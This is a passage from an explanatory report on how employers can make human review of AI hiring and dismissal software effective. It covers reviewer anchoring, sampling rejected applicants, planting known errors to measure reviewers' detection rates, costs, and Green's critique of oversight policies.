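The example also has gaps. The warning tool checks for a failure that the designers already know about, so no alert appears if the transcript is perfect but the rating module undervalues an unusual career. The tool can also only estimate the transcription error rate, because measuring it requires a correct transcript for comparison, and nobody has one for a new applicant. Finally, the manager who oversees the rating also uses it to choose candidates, which is the role conflict that Sterz and colleagues warn about.

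Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that errors may go undetected because there are many applicants and little time. When they filled in the template, they also noticed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This is evidence that the template helps people find faults in a plan, but they did not test whether the overseers in the example would catch bad ratings.

### Design choices and the evidence for them

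Most of the measures that employers can adopt have support from theory, and a few have support from experiments outside hiring.

| Measure | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the score | Tested, but not on employment decisions |
| Giving a written reason | Recommended; some public agencies require it for overrides |
| Sampling rejected candidates | Recommended; simulated for benefit payments |
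| A second reviewer | Tested on visual searches, with mixed results |
| Protected time | Recommended only |
| Authority to reverse | Common in practice, often with poor results |
| Appeals started by the worker | Required by some laws; effect on errors apparently untested |

#### Judging before seeing the score

People who see a number first can anchor on it and pay more attention to whatever agrees with it. Sterz and colleagues therefore suggest that reviewers might form their own view before seeing the software's output.

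*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are design features that make people think analytically, such as asking for a preliminary decision before showing the AI's suggestion. These features significantly reduced overreliance on the AI compared with simply explaining its recommendations. But people tended to prefer the designs they performed worse with, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Reviewers who are allowed to choose their own interface may therefore choose a less effective one.

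Explanations are the more popular remedy, but the evidence that they work is weak. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2024 personnel selection study by Cecil and colleagues in which explanations did not reduce the harm from incorrect AI advice.

Forming a view first can make reviewers harder to mislead, but it can also make them ignore good advice. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge of teaching videos, experts could revise their ratings after seeing the AI's output but rarely did. When the AI was right, they adopted its output in only 16% of instances, although some of their ratings may not have needed changing.

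Jacqueline Schafer, who founded a company that sells software for writing up investigations, argues in SHRM's *The Human Oversight Imperative* that AI should organise the evidence in disciplinary cases. She says it should not take the first pass at deciding who is credible or whether misconduct occurred, because its suggestion could influence the investigator. This is a vendor's recommendation, not a test result, but it is consistent with research on anchoring.

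#### Giving a reason

TechTarget's *AI hiring needs a decision trail* recommends that employers record what the AI highlighted, what the recruiter reviewed and who made the final decision. Such a record would have helped Uber in Amsterdam but might not improve the decisions.

The effect may depend on which decisions the employer asks reviewers to explain. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after every override may stop overriding, even when they think the software is wrong. If approval takes one click and disagreement takes a paragraph, approval is easier. Asking for a sentence in both cases would remove that imbalance, but it would add time to every case, and reviewers could paste in the same sentence each time.

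Some American agencies require both a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) lists this among the practices researchers have yet to evaluate.

#### Sampling rejected candidates

Chief Talent Officer advises employers to ask vendors whether reviewers can search the pool of screened-out applicants. Access alone is not enough, though, because a busy recruiter has little reason to look. Employers can address this by assigning someone to review a random sample of those applicants.

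*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar choice for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. Staff either review only the cases that the AI flags or also carry out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target with flagged cases alone and 25 with both kinds of review. When it flagged all of them, the figures were 21 and 27, though there were still kinds of error it couldn't detect.

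These results depend on assumptions about how well staff correct errors, and it is easier to show that a payment was wrong than that a rejection was. But the reason the results differ would also apply to hiring, because ordinary review can find errors that the software missed.

Checking a sample can also miss mistakes. If a reviewer checks 300 random rejections and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 90 people among 9,000 rejections. (A common rule of thumb for the upper 95% confidence limit is 3 divided by the sample size.) This assumes the reviewer would have recognised every mistake in the sample.

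#### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 30% of errors and their mistakes are independent, together they will catch 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). If they miss the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing, and the total stays at 30%. Two people with the same training who see the same score will probably catch somewhere between 30% and 51%, and closer to 30% if one knows what the other decided.

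The experimental evidence comes from visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images, where people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one earlier study in which adding a second searcher reduced this effect and another in which it did not. The AI Act requires two people to verify a match made by certain biometric identification systems, but has no such rule for hiring software.

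#### Protected time

Protected time means hours that a reviewer can spend on cases without missing another target. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure among the things that undermine oversight, but employers rarely remove it because of the cost.

| Review of 10,000 applications | Hours |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds each | About 56 |
| 3 minutes each | 500 |
| 3 minutes each, by two reviewers | 1,000 |
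| 3 minutes each, for a random sample of 500 | 25 |

Reviewing 10,000 applications would take one person twelve and a half 40-hour weeks at three minutes each, and less than a week and a half at 20 seconds each. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment spent between 19 and 30 seconds on each application, so 20 seconds is realistic.

An employer that allots 100 hours to reviewing 10,000 applications allows an average of 36 seconds for each, even if its policy requires careful consideration.

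Extra time alone will not be enough. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which searchers had to wait before answering and still missed rare targets more often than common ones. Reviewers also need to know what to look for and to believe they might find it.

#### Authority to reverse

Reviewers need authority to correct an algorithm's errors, but those who have it often use it badly. Green notes that officials in most high-stakes public settings can already overrule an algorithm. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards White defendants with the same risk score. Green also cites a more encouraging study of a child welfare service in Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

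Reviewers therefore need, at a minimum, the authority to override the software. The employer also has to make it safe for them to use that authority. The EU's Platform Work Directive, for example, protects reviewers from dismissal for overriding the software. The employer then has to check whether the overrides improve decisions.

#### Appeals

An appeal can correct a mistake that the software didn't detect. The affected person may also know something that no record contains, such as that the warehouse scanner was broken.

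Green objects that appeals rely on individuals to seek help after a decision has harmed them, and that many lack the knowledge or means to do so. A remedy may also come slowly. These objections are more serious for rejected applicants, who usually know less than dismissed employees about what went wrong.

### Testing the reviewer

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether oversight is effective. In one, an auditor uses a checklist, with items such as whether the system has a stop button and whether the reviewer is suitably trained. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) contains similar questions for recruiters, including who is responsible for oversight and whether that person can recognise the risks. Checklists take little effort, but an employer could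 tick every item even if its reviewer misses most errors.

The alternative is to watch people do the job and record whether they notice errors and override them correctly. Langer and colleagues warn that this requires expertise and money, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that it is unclear how often to repeat the test after the software or staff change.

The simplest version of such a test is to insert recommendations that the employer knows to be wrong. Suppose it adds 50 of them to a reviewer's queue over several months and the reviewer catches 15. The estimated detection rate is 15 ÷ 50, or 30%. Because 50 is a small number, chance could have moved the result up or down. One standard way to calculate a 95% interval, the Wilson method, uses the observed rate *p*, the number of planted errors *n*, and *z* = 1.96:

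(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This gives a range of roughly 19% to 44%. The reviewer probably misses more than half of such errors, but the employer cannot conclude that this reviewer is worse than a colleague who caught 20. With 200 planted errors and the same detection rate, the range would narrow to about 24% to 37%.

#### Why this is better than a log of approvals

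A log might show that a reviewer approved 9,850 of 10,000 recommendations, but not how many of those approvals were mistakes. In the test, the employer knows that all 50 recommendations should have been overridden, so each of the 35 approvals is a mistake.

The employer should also include recommendations that it knows are correct. Otherwise a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything the software suggests. Wrongful overrides are harder to measure because even a rate of 1% or 2% matters. If a reviewer overturned 4 of 200 correct recommendations, the rate would be 2%, with a confidence interval of about 0.8% to 5%. Within that range, the reviewer could be making the results either better or worse.

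#### What makes a planted error a fair test

Tests that use obvious errors overstate how well people catch mistakes. In *EduPanel*, experts detected 29% of planted errors when the AI's rating was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three, and 55% when it was off by four. An employer should therefore report detection rates separately for glaring and subtle mistakes. Glaring mistakes will be easier to create, because people can agree that they are wrong.

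Airports have long used this kind of test. They project images of guns and explosives onto X-rays of real luggage, tell the screener afterwards that the threat was artificial, and identify staff who miss too many. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, caution that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective. The equivalent problem in hiring would be a planted CV that looks as if it was written for a test.

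The test can also change the behaviour it measures. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in only 10% of the ordinary trials. The students found more Ts in those trials when the researchers added 50 extra trials with known targets and feedback. In another experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it had appeared in the extra trials. The researchers attribute the benefit mainly to people coming to believe that targets were more common.

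If this finding carries over from searching for letters to reading applications, reviewers might catch more real mistakes when their employer plants errors permanently, though mainly mistakes that resemble the planted ones. But an employer that runs the test for a single week could overestimate how well its reviewers do for the rest of the year. An employer that plants only wrongly rejected graduates could even draw reviewers' attention away from wrongly rejected carers.

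#### Protecting real candidates

The planted cases used to test reviewers should be invented, or adapted from old applications that the employer has a lawful basis to use, with identifying details removed. An employer should not attach a false rejection recommendation to a real, strong applicant, because that person could lose the job if the reviewer misses the error.

Fictional applications planted to test reviewers could harm real candidates by taking one of 40 interview places, making the next candidate look weaker, or using up the reviewer's time shortly before a deadline. The employer needs to give reviewers extra time for the planted applications and remove them before it compares candidates or sends any invitations. It also needs to keep them out of the data it uses to retrain the software or monitor discrimination.

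Tests of dismissal decisions need even more care. A fictional allegation about a real employee could damage their reputation even if the employer later explained that it was a test, so these tests should use complete fictional files outside the live system. Reviewers would then know they were being tested, which makes the results less realistic, but this is acceptable to protect employees' reputations.

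Reviewers also deserve some protection. They should know that the employer plants errors, even if they don't know which cases contain them. A result as uncertain as 19% to 44% is a poor reason to discipline anyone, particularly if the employer allowed only 20 seconds for each case.

### The strongest version of the crisis-judgement role

With these tools, an employer could build a much better crisis-judgement role than one in which specialists wait for the software to express doubt.

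Designing an oversight role would begin with escalation triggers that do not depend only on the software's confidence. The audio warning in Gaube and colleagues' example is one, because it responds to the quality of the recording, not the rating. Another would flag every rejected applicant who meets all the published requirements, however low their score. A third would respond to a sudden change in the rejection rate for one group. In dismissals, the employee's statement that the records are wrong should be enough to trigger escalation. The employer could also send every proposed dismissal to a person, although that would make the review of dismissals routine.

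Specialists would also examine a random sample of the cases that no trigger flagged. Reading each case before seeing its score would give them regular practice on ordinary applications. The employer might need to sample small groups more heavily. If 2% of applicants have long career gaps, a random sample of 500 would include only about ten such applicants.

The sample is more informative when the employer has also tested its reviewers with planted errors. Suppose specialists find eight wrongful rejections among 500 sampled cases, and in testing they caught 30% of the planted errors. The sample then probably contains about 27 errors (8 ÷ 0.3), or 5.3% of the cases. Given the uncertainty in the detection rate, the true number could be between 18 and 42. An employer that counted only the eight would estimate an error rate of 1.6%.

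To act on such a finding, the specialists would need the power to suspend the system without first persuading the manager whose vacancies it fills. They would also need the power to reopen past decisions, because a suspension doesn't help the people the system has already wrongly rejected. The employer should agree in advance what error rate would lead to a suspension, because it will be tempted to raise the limit once it knows the result.

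Finally, anyone affected could ask for a review by someone who had no part in the original decision.

#### What it would cost

The following figures are invented, apart from the appeals, which assume as before that 5% of 9,900 rejected applicants ask for a review.

| Work for 10,000 applications | Cases | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that a trigger flags | 600 | 15 | 150 |
| Random sample of other cases | 500 | 3 | 25 |
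| Appeals | 495 | 15 | 124 |
| Total | 1,595 | – | 299 |

This total is about 40% less than the 500 hours needed to spend three minutes on every application, but more than five times the 56 hours needed to spend 20 seconds on each. It also leaves out time spent monitoring group statistics, preparing planted errors and reopening old decisions. An employer that now gives each application 20 seconds would have to spend much more on staff, although employers usually adopt the role to spend less.

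#### Whether it is still a crisis-judgement role

Strictly speaking, these specialists are not kept only for strategy and emergencies, because they read a sample of ordinary applications every week and can change the results. The employer could keep the role within those limits by letting them study the sample without correcting anything, but they would then have to leave in place decisions they knew were wrong.

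The arrangement is better described as selective review combined with continuous monitoring. It fixes many of the problems with having people wait for emergencies, mainly by giving them routine work again.

If no case appears twice in the table, 8,405 of the 10,000 applicants still receive a decision that no person has considered. The employer learns from sampling how often the software is wrong about people like them, but nobody reviews their individual cases.

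### Overseeing the system instead of each decision

Some would say those 8,405 applicants are better off with a well-tested system than with a tired recruiter who spends 20 seconds on each of them. Someone who corrects a faulty threshold can improve thousands of decisions at once, and can test the correction before it affects anyone.

Green examined 41 policy documents that rely on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that most of the evidence contradicts their assumption that people can reliably correct algorithms. He thinks these policies also do harm, because the promise of a human reviewer makes a flawed system seem safe to adopt, and because frontline staff take the blame for their leaders' choices if it goes wrong. One of his examples is the Austrian public employment service, which praised the precision of the algorithm it used to help decide what support job seekers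 received, but called it merely a "second opinion" when critics objected.

He proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it, in two stages. In the first, it explains in writing why the algorithm is appropriate. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how much individual discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved to be. An algorithm that had passed rigorous tests could largely take over decisions that need little discretion. Where a decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. They should also decide alone in the mixed cases, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

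If the agency plans to rely on reviewers, it must also show that they can do the job. Green suggests running experiments first with members of the public, to find the obvious problems, and then with the professionals who would use the system, followed by monitoring after it goes live. Everyone should assume the oversight will not work until there is evidence that it does.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the algorithm.

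Applied to employers, the first stage would require a company to test its reviewers with known errors before buying the software, whereas companies usually point to their reviewers only after a complaint. Software could probably check whether applicants hold a required licence, but people would still decide dismissals for misconduct, which depend on intentions and circumstances. The second stage is harder to apply to employers because a private company has no electorate. A works council, union or regulator could fill part of that role, but many workplaces have no council or union, and applicants don't belong to either.

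#### The objection that nobody hears the individual

Approving a system means judging its decisions in general, which doesn't settle whether a particular employee should be dismissed. If the software is right 97% of the time, that rate doesn't show whether it was right about an employee who says that the scanner was broken. The people who approved the system didn't know about the scanner either. Green recognises part of this problem, which is why he wants people to keep making the decisions whose circumstances are hard to classify in advance.

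The strength of the objection depends on what a review is for. If its only purpose is to reduce errors, an employer should choose whichever arrangement produces the fewest, which might sometimes be a tested system without individual review. But many people believe that someone about to lose their livelihood is owed a hearing, even if it rarely changes the result. On that view, a lower error rate cannot replace a hearing, just as an accurate method of predicting guilt could not replace a trial.

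A hearing still has to be able to change the result. An employee who explains about the scanner has not had a hearing if the manager can't reverse the dismissal or has already decided to follow the software. Those who defend individual review on grounds of fairness therefore have as much reason to test reviewers as those who care only about accuracy.

Each of the two kinds of oversight also produces information needed for the other. An appeal can reveal that scanners fail regularly in one warehouse, which would be a reason to suspend the system for everyone who works there. If a statistical check shows that the software marks down non-native speakers, reviewers would know what to look for in the next applicant's file.

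The case for giving each person a hearing is strongest for dismissals, which are few and serious and depend on facts the employee may know best. It is weaker when 10,000 people apply for 100 places, because even a conscientious employer could not hear everyone and most rejections would be right. In that situation, testing the system and checking a sample of its rejections may protect applicants better than a reviewer who has 20 seconds for each of them.
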